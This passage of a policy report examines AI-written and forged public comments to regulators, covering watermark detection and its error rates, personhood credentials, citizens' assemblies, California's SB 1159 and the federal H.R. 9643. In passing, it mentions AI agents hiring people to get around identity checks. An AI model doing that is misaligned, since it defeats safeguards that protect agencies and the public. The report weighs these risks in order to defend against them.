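Both dates have now passed, so the duty applies to old and new systems alike.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply with the act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says the code adds no new obligations. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the AI providers. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. Signing commits a company to the code but doesn't prove that its text already carries a working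 mark.

The code's two main techniques are signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media. Companies can also choose to keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce. For ordinary text, a watermark alone is enough. Kaamel, a compliance company, says that text of more than 200 tokens should generally carry one, while very short text may be exempt. This threshold is sensible given how the test works, but it leaves out the many public comments that are shorter than 150 words.

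Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use AI to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, stresses how narrow this duty is. A private email to a council would seldom count as published text, and a campaign group that reviews its letters and takes responsibility for them could probably rely on the exemption.

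The European rule has some effect elsewhere, because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit its mark to one region and so marks text worldwide. An American agency may therefore receive comments that are marked because of EU law. However, neither California's act nor OpenAI's current policy would result in a mark in a comment that a Californian writes with ChatGPT.

### What a found mark proves

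A clear match in a long text is good evidence that a particular company's model wrote or reworked a substantial part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that a match cannot show whether Claude invented a comment or instead translated or heavily edited it. The title of United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the same distinction.

The mark also contains no information about the user. If all 20,000 emails to an air board carried Claude's watermark, they could have come from one contractor's account or from 20,000 residents who each asked for help.

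The reliability of a watermark match depends on the test's error rates. If 2,000 of 20,000 comments, each about 200 tokens long, came from ChatGPT with a watermark, OpenAI's test would correctly flag 1,600 and wrongly flag 180 at its reported rates. If the people submitting those 2,000 comments had all changed a quarter of the words, the test would correctly flag only 340 and still wrongly flag 180, so about a third of all flags would be wrong. Before relying on a match, staff should ask for the score and the length of the text as well as the verdict.

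### Why a missing mark proves nothing

If a detector finds no mark in a comment, the text may have come from a person, from ChatGPT in a country where OpenAI doesn't mark text, or from an open model. Editing may have removed a mark, the comment may be too short to test, or staff may have used the wrong company's detector.

Suppose staff think a long comment is equally likely to be human or machine-written, and half of all machine-written comments come from services that mark text. Staff run tests for every mark, which together catch 80% of marked comments and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. If the tests find nothing, the probability that a machine wrote the comment falls from 50% to 38%. If the writers of marked comments usually change a quarter of the words, so that the tests catch only 17% of those comments, the probability falls only to 48%. If a covert operator has deliberately chosen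 an unmarked model, the result provides no evidence about that operator's comments.

People may nonetheless read a missing mark as a sign of authenticity. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's act, warns that visible labels can imply that anything unlabelled is genuine. An agency would make the same mistake if it removed the marked comments and published a count of the rest as "human", because that count would exclude the worker's translated letter and include the contractor's 20,000.

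## Proving that a real person stands behind a submission

A watermark check would flag the worker's translated letter, which she stands behind, and miss the contractor's 20,000 emails, which nobody stands behind. An agency can avoid this mistake by checking, when a comment arrives, whether a real person is sending it and, ideally, whether that person has already sent one. The worker would pass however much of the wording came from Claude, while the contractor would need the help of thousands of people to get all the emails accepted.

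The available checks differ greatly in strength and in how much trouble they cause:

| Check | What it stops | What it costs the commenter | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA, a tick box or puzzle meant to block software | The simplest scripts | Usually seconds | AI solvers, paid human solvers, false names |
| Email confirmation | Use of an address the sender can't open | A minute and a working inbox | One operator with thousands of inboxes |
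| Code sent by post or phone | Most invented addresses and numbers | Days of waiting for a letter, or a phone | Several names at one address, virtual phone numbers |
| Government login | Most invented people and repeat submissions | An account, identity documents and anonymity | Stolen or borrowed accounts |
| Personhood credential | Unlimited submissions by one person | One enrolment and usually a smartphone | Rented credentials |

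All five also let through text that the sender has never read.

### From CAPTCHAs to government logins

Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, wrote that Regulations.gov used the reCAPTCHA v2 CAPTCHA and that further checks were planned. That version offers little protection now. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that passes every one of its challenges in no more attempts than a person needs.

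CAPTCHAs can still put people off. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) timed 1,000 online workers. The tick-box version took a median of 3.7 seconds, but a common picture puzzle took 18 to 32 seconds, and people got it right only 71% to 81% of the time. Earlier research reported a bot that solved the same kind of puzzle in about 15 seconds with 98% accuracy. Older workers were slower on almost every type of CAPTCHA. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) found that people's first attempt at a tick box took 35% longer than their tenth, so a resident who comments once in ten years will probably be among the slowest.

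In a follow-up to the timing study, 174 of the 574 people who started a paid task (30%) gave up before finishing its series of CAPTCHAs. That figure is too high for a single CAPTCHA, but between a quarter and a half of those who gave up did so before solving the first one, or roughly 8% to 15% of everyone who started. Some of them may have left for other reasons. An agency could measure its own losses by counting how many people open the comment form, reach the check and finish.

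Email confirmation proves that the sender can open an inbox. It would stop a forger who enters a stranger's real address, and the unexpected message might alert the stranger. But a forger can give the stranger's name with a different address, and anyone who owns a web domain can receive mail at as many addresses as they like. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that email addresses and phone numbers aren't scarce enough to show that two users are different people. Text-message codes have the same weakness because forgers can obtain virtual numbers.

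Sending a verification code by post makes fake identities harder to use because someone has to collect each letter. Consul, the open-source software that Madrid developed for its public participation site, supports this. A city can check a resident's details against its own register, then post a code to the address on file. The city can require the code only for final votes and let people join the discussion without it.

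With a check like this, a comment stays unconfirmed if nobody enters the code. The South Coast team contacted people afterwards and could not settle in advance how to interpret silence. The drawback is that some real people never enter the code. If 10,000 residents write in and 60% of them enter it, the city loses 4,000 genuine comments, even if there were no forgeries to catch. People who have just moved or have no fixed address would be overrepresented among those 4,000.

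A government login can confirm a legal name and prevent the same account from responding twice. Its reliability depends on how the government checked people when they opened their accounts. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence, so a remote check may let a forger open an account. The login can also give officials a list of named people who oppose the government's plans. Estonia's national ID card, for example, lets citizens sign documents online but isn't meant to hide who signed.

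### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is one real person, without revealing which person. Adler and colleagues set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace or link what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. One design that would meet both works like this:

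1. **Enrolment.** A person shows the issuer some evidence that depends on the offline world, such as a passport or a visit to an office. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
2. **Issue.** The person's phone creates a long secret number. The issuer signs the number without seeing it, a technique called a blind signature, and records only that this person has now had a credential.
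3. **Proof.** When the person comments, the phone sends the agency a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the agency that the phone holds a validly signed secret, without revealing the secret or the signature.
4. **Docket code.** The phone combines the secret with the docket's public number to produce a code, and proves that it did so correctly.
5. **Renewal.** The credential expires after a time, or the holder has to confirm their identity again, so that a stolen credential doesn't work forever.

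According to Adler and colleagues, the method relies on AI being unable to appear in person or forge sound cryptography.

Suppose Maria, a nurse, wants to comment on a rule about gas heaters and another about hospital staffing. The two dockets have the public numbers 5 and 7, and the secret on her phone is 6. Her phone raises the docket's number to the power of her secret, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder:

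code = (docket number)^secret mod 23

| Docket | Calculation | Maria's code |
|---|---|---|
| Gas heaters | 5⁶ = 15,625, remainder after dividing by 23 | 8 |
| Hospital staffing | 7⁶ = 117,649, remainder after dividing by 23 | 4 |

If Maria sends another comment about heaters, her phone produces 8 again, and the agency can see it already has a comment from this credential. It could block the second comment or replace the first with it. For a rulemaking, it would often be better to keep both and count them as coming from one person, since Maria may have found new evidence.

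Her staffing comment arrives with the code 4. With numbers this small, anyone could try all 22 possible secrets and discover that 8 and 4 both come from 6. Real systems use numbers so large that this search is impractical, so the two agencies could pool their records without learning that the same person had written to both. The issuer couldn't tell them either, because it never saw the secret. But if Maria mentions night shifts at the same small hospital in both comments, a reader may still guess that one nurse wrote them.

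The limit applies to each issuer separately. If an agency accepts credentials from three issuers, one person could comment three times with three unrelated codes, and a campaign of 20,000 comments would need at least 6,667 people. Adler and colleagues accept this, arguing that several issuers give people a choice and prevent any one issuer from gaining too much power, while still keeping the number of credentials per person small.

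Limiting each credential to one account would also help an online forum. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that small groups could use realistic bots to create the illusion of a majority. With this limit, an operator who wanted to add 50 accounts to a Polis discussion would have to recruit dozens of real people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, developed by a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A person visits a device called an Orb, which scans their irises so that the system can check whether they have enrolled before. Their phone can then prove that they are a unique human, using a separate code for each service.

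Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported 17.9 million sign-ups in April, about 1.1 million of them in North America, well under 1% of that region's population. In July Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, said that more than 39 million people had joined the network. Only a little over 18 million of them had verified themselves at an Orb, so the larger figure doesn't show how many people could prove that they are unique. Members had used more than 475 million proofs by July.

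World released its app in more than 150 countries in October, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human. An agency that required World ID would therefore shut out nearly everyone in its area. The partners named in Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026) are businesses such as Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, so their experience may not apply to a public consultation, where a person who gives up on verification loses a say in a decision.

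### The EU's digital identity wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, an app that can hold an identity card and other official documents. Each wallet contains a set of identity data that must be unique within the member state. According to a European Commission discussion paper, proving possession of this data would be enough to show that the user is human.

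The EU digital identity wallet is behind schedule. Member states have until December 24, 2026 to deliver one, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. In early December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission is still working on the certification requirements. The Latvian official also said that the wallet will be optional, so a consultation that required one would exclude people who exercised their right not to have one.

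Porcelli examines whether the wallet could serve as an anonymous proof of personhood and finds two obstacles. A website that reads the identity data directly can recognise the same person on later visits, and it must first register with the authorities. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check the wallet and give the person a limited number of blind-signed tokens. A website can then accept a token without registering or learning who holds it.

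This would work for controlling access to web pages but is not yet good enough for a consultation. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but current wallet designs let a user delete that pseudonym and create another, so a determined person could collect a new batch of tokens each time. The tokens also don't give a website a lasting code for recognising a commenter. Porcelli says that comments and votes would need a separate pseudonym for each site, which the wallet's current specifications for zero-knowledge proofs do not include.

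Some of the missing technology is nearly ready. A phone can already produce a zero-knowledge proof about a document in a digital wallet in under a second, but the published version reveals at least one personal detail, and the EU's reference app has not enabled the feature. Until wallets limit each person to one pseudonym per consultation, an agency that needs to prevent repeat responses would have to use a login that identifies people.

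### Anonymity and access

A whistleblower at a gas company, or a tenant whose landlord sits on the council, might comment only if nobody can find out who they are. Adler and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's description of anonymous speech as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". A personhood credential protects these people much better than a government login, because the agency never receives a name.

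But the protection is incomplete, because the agency's server still sees a network address, which might lead back to the commenter. In Porcelli's scheme, a government that ran the issuer would know who had collected tokens and when, though not where they had used them. People may also stay silent because they don't believe the assurances, and an agency can't easily prove to a nervous employee that a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing.

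Access is a more serious problem. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Porcelli's scheme would exclude people who live outside the EU or lack a suitable device. A fisher in Morocco may have a direct interest in an EU fisheries rule, and an immigrant farmworker in California may know more about a pesticide than most citizens do.

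Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional. This keeps the process open, but a campaign firm can then send its emails through the unverified channel. An agency could therefore read arguments from both channels but report the totals separately. If 3,000 verified people split evenly on a heater rule and 20,000 unverified emails all oppose it, the board has good reason to contact a sample of the unverified senders before relying on their number. It should still consider an unverified email that identifies an error in the cost estimate.

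Adler and colleagues acknowledge that even an optional check could lead readers to dismiss comments that lack a credential. Staff who look for errors in a draft should therefore read each comment before they see whether its sender was verified.

### The power of issuers

An issuer decides who counts as a person, so it could refuse credentials to a disfavoured group or revoke those of its critics. Under Porcelli's scheme, a state could stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data, but the tokens they already held would work until they expired.

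An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. A government consulting the public on its own policy would be especially tempted to do this. Privacy makes the fraud harder to detect, because the codes from 10,000 invented citizens would look like any others and nobody could trace them to names that an auditor might check. Regular audits of the enrolment records would help, as would publishing the number of credentials issued in each district. Published counts would reveal a problem if a district with 40,000 adults had 55,000 credentials, but an issuer that added only 2,000 might go unnoticed.

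Having several issuers limits the damage any one issuer can do by excluding people, but it gives a dishonest operator more chances to find a weak one. An agency would need a published list of the issuers it accepts and a quick way to remove one. Private issuers may also have financial motives. Adler and colleagues note that some existing systems are tied to a cryptocurrency. They also note that governments have restricted data collection by Worldcoin, World's predecessor, though some later lifted the restrictions.

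### Rented credentials and unread comments

People can lend or sell their credentials. Idena, a blockchain project, verified its members through online tests that everyone took at the same time. Porcelli cites research showing that organisers still assembled hidden pools of accounts, whose members received at most a payment for letting the organisers use their keys. In May 2022, 23 organisers or groups held about 40% or more of all accounts.

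Limiting each person to one credential still makes a large campaign much more expensive. The broadband industry paid about 50 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments its campaign filed in the net neutrality docket. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting around identity checks, at a median price of $25. At that price, the same number of comments would cost about $212 million and require millions of willing people. But a local campaign of 500 comments would cost only $12,500, which a developer with a large project at stake could easily afford. Supporters might also lend their credentials for free.

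Checking the holder's face each time would make a stolen credential harder to use. World ID has a face check that runs on the user's phone, and *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft alternative that would run in a protected part of a cloud server. Neither would stop someone from showing their own face and then submitting a text they were paid to send.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) considers "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person at a set time and each receives one anonymous token. If these events are held simultaneously, nobody can collect tokens at more than one. An operator could still pay people to attend, but would have to find a different person for every token and get them to the event.

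A genuine, unpaid credential holder may also submit something they have not read. Adler and colleagues note that someone could verify an account and then hand it to an AI agent. Axios reports that the technology companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to show that a real person approved an AI system's action. Such tools would prove that someone approved a submission, but that person could have done so without opening it.

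The form could ask the sender to confirm each factual claim about their own life, such as owning a gas heater or having a child with asthma. Someone in a hurry could still tick every box, but if a claim was untrue, they would have made a specific false statement instead of merely forwarding a bad letter.

### Choosing participants at random

A public body can also limit fake participants by choosing whom to hear from. In a citizens' assembly, organisers send invitations to randomly chosen people or addresses. From those who accept, they randomly select a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members then meet in person, usually over several weekends, to hear evidence, question experts and vote on recommendations.

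Inviting people at randomly chosen addresses makes false identities almost useless. Suppose a city has 200,000 addresses and sends 10,000 invitations for an assembly of 50. An operator who controls 100 of the addresses can expect five invitations. If the operator accepts all five and other residents accept 500, the operator will get about half a seat on average, and a real person will have to turn up to fill any seat won. On an open forum without identity checks, the same operator could add 100 participants in an afternoon.

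Recruitment is the weak point. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 randomly chosen members, removed seven replacement members in early 2018 after learning that a polling company's recruiter had found them through personal contacts. Organisers can reduce this risk by drawing names in public and independently checking each member's address.

Random selection also excludes people. In the example, about 95% of the people invited did not accept. Those who accepted would probably have more free time and more interest in politics. The second draw can correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure. Pay, childcare and interpreters help, but a carer who can't leave home for a weekend may still have to decline. An assembly also costs far more per participant than a web form.

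Assembly members can still be covertly influenced after they are chosen. Someone could send them AI-written emails between meetings or give the assembly a report from an invented institute. Members could also read out arguments that a chatbot wrote. But they can question witnesses face to face and compare notes with each other, and the organisers know whose votes they are counting.

A randomly chosen assembly is much better at showing what an informed cross-section of the public would accept than at uncovering little-known facts. If 200 of the city's 200,000 residents know that the council counted delivery vans on a day when the market was closed, an assembly of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including one of them, but any of the 200 can write in to an open consultation. A city could therefore invite comments from everyone, have staff check the factual claims, and give the checked evidence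 to the assembly, so that the number of emails on each side doesn't affect the result.

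## Legal duties on agencies, campaign firms and commenters

Even with identity checks, an open consultation will receive some messages that the named senders never approved, and the law determines whether anyone has to answer for them. Suppose a California state agency proposes to ban a weedkiller within a quarter of a mile of schools. The manufacturer pays a consultant to fight the ban, and the consultant hires a campaign firm, whose AI writes 12,000 differently worded emails. None of them mentions the manufacturer. The named senders have little in common:

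- 7,000 people read their email and chose to send it.
- 3,000 people ticked a box about food prices two years ago and never saw the email.
- 2,000 people know nothing about it. A subcontractor took their names from a marketing list and made up records of their consent.

The 7,000 willing senders can be held responsible for what they signed, but the other 5,000 did nothing. The subcontractor forged the consent records but wrote no emails. The campaign firm wrote and sent the emails but can say it trusted the subcontractor. The consultant and the manufacturer paid for everything and may have deliberately avoided asking how the campaign worked. In the net neutrality case, contractors paid the penalties, but the broadband companies behind the campaign did not. The agency deceived nobody, but it still has to handle the emails properly and explain its decision.

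### California's SB 1159

California now has a law on AI and public participation. The governor signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026. Nobody had voted against it in either house, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. The text that the California Legislature passed has three main provisions:

1. In seven state laws on subjects such as public records, open meetings and rulemaking, "person" and similar terms do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots.
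2. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, including as assistive technology, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
3. Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise engaged with it.

The third provision fills a gap in California's older bot law, which covers only bots that deceive people in order to sell something or influence an election (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)*, 2026). The older law therefore doesn't cover bots that mislead a regulator.

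In the weedkiller campaign, the 7,000 willing senders did nothing wrong, since each used AI to send one email. The 3,000 old tick-boxes are harder to judge because the act does not define consent. The 2,000 forged emails look like a clear violation, but one may be hard to prove against anyone. The subcontractor knew the consent was false but did not use AI, and the campaign firm, which did, may not have known. A court might decide that the firm ignored obvious warning signs, or that the subcontractor was responsible for what the firm's AI did with the names. A simpler ban on submitting comments in someone's name without their consent, by any method, would avoid this problem and also cover forgers who use an ordinary script or type the comments by hand.

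The act sets no penalty for faking a person's participation and does not name an enforcer. California's Unfair Competition Law may help, since it lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act. If a court treated every forged email as a separate violation, the 2,000 emails could cost the firm up to $5 million. The Unfair Competition Law probably would not cover an individual who forged comments as a hobby, because that is not a business practice.

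### Detecting a violation

SB 1159 allows agencies to check for AI with the tools that AI companies must provide under the AI Transparency Act. Those tools do not cover text, so they would not help with the 12,000 emails, but they might detect a fake photo of crop damage or a recorded statement from someone who does not exist. An agency could still use a commercial text detector, but the act sets no accuracy standard for such detectors and gives wrongly flagged commenters no right of appeal.

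Two civil liberties groups objected to the June draft. Oakland Privacy said officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments were human, and would probably have to invade people's privacy to decide accurately. California's open-meetings law for local government, the Brown Act, lets people comment anonymously or under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared an agency could declare a person to be an AI, then refuse their records request or leave out their comment. It also wanted to protect reporters and researchers who use AI to send one records request to many agencies. Both groups argued that agencies already have the power to narrow excessive requests.

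The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by adding the protection for people's own use of AI and the ban on faking participation. These changes largely meet the concern about people who need AI to take part. They do less for a reporter who asks 500 cities for the same document in one day, because the act does not specify whether to count the single request each city receives or the total. The amendments also leave officials to judge who is human.

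Supporters included associations of cities and counties and the Bay Area air district, which had received forged emails. The associations argued that automated submissions could overwhelm staff and crowd out real members of the public. The fear is reasonable, but they somewhat exaggerated the evidence. They wrote that "many" people in the South Coast check did not know about the emails sent in their names. Only five people had replied, and three of them denied involvement.

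In its findings, the legislature cites British services that generate planning objections. One, Objector, scans a planning application, ranks the grounds for objection and writes the resident's letter. SB 1159 would allow a Californian to use a similar service to oppose one nearby project, so the act would not reduce the number of such letters. The committee conceded in its analysis that no agency currently treats AI as a person, and that "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The new definition could still help an agency turn away an AI agent that files requests for nobody in particular, but the ban on faking participation matters more for covert campaigns.

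### Federal guidance

No federal statute deals specifically with AI-written comments. A general criminal law punishes people who knowingly make materially false statements to the government, whether or not they use AI. Prosecutors could have trouble proving that a false statement was material, because it must be capable of influencing the decision. If an agency says it does not decide by the number of comments, a defendant can argue that another comment repeating a familiar argument under a false name could not have influenced it.

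Most of the federal material is advice to agencies, including ACUS's nonbinding 2021 recommendations. These advise agencies to flag computer-generated comments and to let people whose names were misused ask for the comment to be removed or made anonymous. According to GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, they also suggest posting one example of a set of identical comments or reporting how many there were.

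In November 2024, Revesz set out the White House's approach, describing tools for grouping similar comments and a working group where agencies shared advice on false names. One tool had reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. An executive order from President Biden prompted this work. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, though agencies may still use the tools. Revesz's statement remains on an archived website as a historical document.

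ACUS has returned to the subject. In April 2026 it advertised for consultants on a project called "Processing Public Comments in Rulemaking" (Notice & Comment, *ACUS Update*, 2026). Its request for public views on how agencies collect, share and answer comments is open until December 28, 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*, 2026), so new recommendations are some way off.

### The tax agency's missing policy

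In July 2026, GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no policy on mass comments or on comments written with AI. IRS officials said they had no way to identify AI-written comments. They had software that finds near-duplicates but had used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because uploading the comments took so long.

The IRS had already received AI-written comments. Its 2023 proposal on digital assets such as cryptocurrency drew 44,821 posted comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written "spam" would drown out their concerns. Officials said the varied wording of the AI comments had added to their workload.

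GAO recommended a policy for identifying, documenting and dealing with such comments. The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, disagreed, saying its existing guidelines reflected long experience and were deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments. The Treasury has a point about past campaigns, since the officials said that neither the digital assets comments nor a template campaign on clean hydrogen had substantially delayed the rules. But they also said they had enough staff "at the time". A written policy would take little effort and would help the IRS treat campaigns the same way whichever side they support.

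### H.R. 9643

The Comment Integrity and Management Act (H.R. 9643), a bill in Congress, would require every agency that takes electronic comments to have such a policy. As introduced, it is nearly identical to the amended text of H.R. 7528, a bill from the previous Congress that did not become law (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2024).

The committee chairman, James Comer, offered a revised version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). Under it, agencies would have to:

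- verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
- label mass comments, where practicable;
- adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year, and publish it where practicable.

The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and GAO would have two years to report on how to identify computer-generated comments and how common they are. The bill contains no penalties and places no duties on campaign firms or their clients. It also states that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments.

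Suppose the weedkiller rule were federal. A strict check for human senders might block the campaign firm's platform, including the emails from 7,000 willing people. A weak check might let one employee pass and then upload the whole batch. The bill's label for mass comments would probably be more useful. The bill defines these as identical or "substantively identical" comments, which should include AI letters that make the same argument in different words. Readers would then know that the 12,000 emails belonged together, but not that a manufacturer had paid for them.

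The original bill would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the rest. Comer's version leaves this out. The change would mean more work for agencies but is better for detecting fraud, because people can't recognise a forged comment in their name if the agency hasn't posted it.

The House Oversight Committee approved an amended bill on July 22, 2026. The bill's sponsor, Clay Higgins, says in the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that it includes changes to address the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". But the vote was 24 to 19 along party lines, with Republicans in favour, Legis1 reports. That vote is the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

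### What courts require of an agency

A court can strike down a federal agency's rule if the agency handles comments badly. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this includes a rule made without considering an important aspect of the problem. Agencies also have to respond to significant comments, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were correct. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court put an air pollution plan on hold because the EPA had probably not adequately answered significant comments asking whether the plan would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

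These duties concern the content of a comment more than its sender. Suppose one of the 2,000 forged emails points out that the agency measured how far the weedkiller drifts with a sprayer that farmers no longer use. If staff deleted every suspicious email unread and nobody else made the point, a court could well send the rule back to the agency. IRS officials told GAO that they must consider unique comments whether or not AI generated them.

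Discounting a comment is usually safer than ignoring it. The agency need not give any weight to the number 12,000. It can also disbelieve a story about a sick child if the supposed parent does not exist, though it should record why. But it cannot safely dismiss the sprayer argument just because a detector flagged the text.

The law on sorting comments by machine is less settled. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court allowed subordinates to sift the evidence but required the official making the decision to consider it. An AI tool that groups comments for staff to read is fairly similar to a subordinate. An agency would find it much harder to defend a tool that reads the comments and drafts the replies without officials seeing either.

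Skerry suggests that an agency may have to explain to a court what its AI tool was for, how staff prompted it and how they checked the results. Commenters first need to know that the agency used AI. In October 2025 Student Defense, a student advocacy group, sued the Department of Education to find out how much it had used AI in rulemaking, after signs that it had used it to review and answer comments.

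Even a proven mistake may not be enough to overturn a rule, because courts disregard errors that did not affect the outcome. If the tool lost a farmer's letter about the sprayer but the agency answered the same point when a university raised it, the rule would probably survive. These federal standards do not apply directly to state agencies or local boards. Courts generally give elected local bodies more freedom when they make policy.

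### What a campaign firm could have to disclose

Neither SB 1159 nor H.R. 9643 requires a campaign firm to name its client, and ordinary lobbying law often does not either. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act does not treat a written comment in a public proceeding as a lobbying contact. Washington State, however, requires sponsors of larger public campaigns on legislation to register and report their spending.

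A law could instead require firms to file a short statement with each batch of messages, and require agencies to publish enough of the docket for outsiders to check. In the weedkiller campaign, these duties would have revealed different things:

| Duty | Would have revealed | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the client | One manufacturer paid for all 12,000 emails | Which senders had agreed |
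| State who or what wrote the messages | AI wrote them, so the varied wording is not a sign of independent effort | The client and the forged names |
| Keep proof of consent | 3,000 people had agreed only to something about food prices, two years earlier | The 2,000 forgeries, unless someone checks the records with the people named |
| Publish every comment, with its arrival time and the platform that sent it | All 12,000 came through one firm, and people could find their own names | The client, and any forgery that nobody notices |

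A duty to name the client works only if it covers the company that ultimately pays. Otherwise, a campaign firm hired through a consultant could name only the consultant, and the agency would learn little. The duty also raises a constitutional problem. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities report their major donors to the state, because the state had not tailored it narrowly enough. A rule limited to paid campaigns that send more than, say, 500 messages would be easier to defend, and it would not cover a parents' group that writes to the agency about its own school.

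The duty to tell the agency that AI wrote the messages is probably the least useful of these, because it would apply equally to the 7,000 sincere emails and the 2,000 forged ones, and staff might discount both.

Proof of consent would reveal the most about the senders. For each person, the firm would keep the text they saw, the date, the web page and what they clicked. Since a firm can invent such records, the agency would still need to contact a random sample of the people named. One in six of the weedkiller emails is a forgery, so if staff reach 30 people, the probability that none of them is a victim is (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.4%. If only 1% of a batch were forged, the same check would find a forgery just 26% of the time.

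The law should also make the campaign firm responsible for any records it relies on, whoever collected them. The firm could then no longer avoid liability by saying it had trusted a subcontractor, and would have good reason to make its own calls to check the records before sending anything. The drawback is that the firm would hold a file on thousands of people's political opinions, so it should give the agency only the records in the sample and delete the rest after a fixed period.

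Publishing every comment lets outsiders do some of this checking without relying on the firm. A local reporter could phone 50 of the senders, and a researcher could see that the emails came through one platform. But publication can expose a farmworker who criticises an employer, so people still need a way to comment anonymously. Network addresses should stay private too, although an independent auditor could examine them under a duty of confidentiality. An auditor with that access could have checked the official finding of fraud in the UK vaping consultation.

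If the agency posts the weedkiller emails a month before its decision, people can report forgeries while staff can still correct the count and contact others on the list. Once the decision is made, posting the emails only lets people use their reports to support a complaint or a lawsuit.
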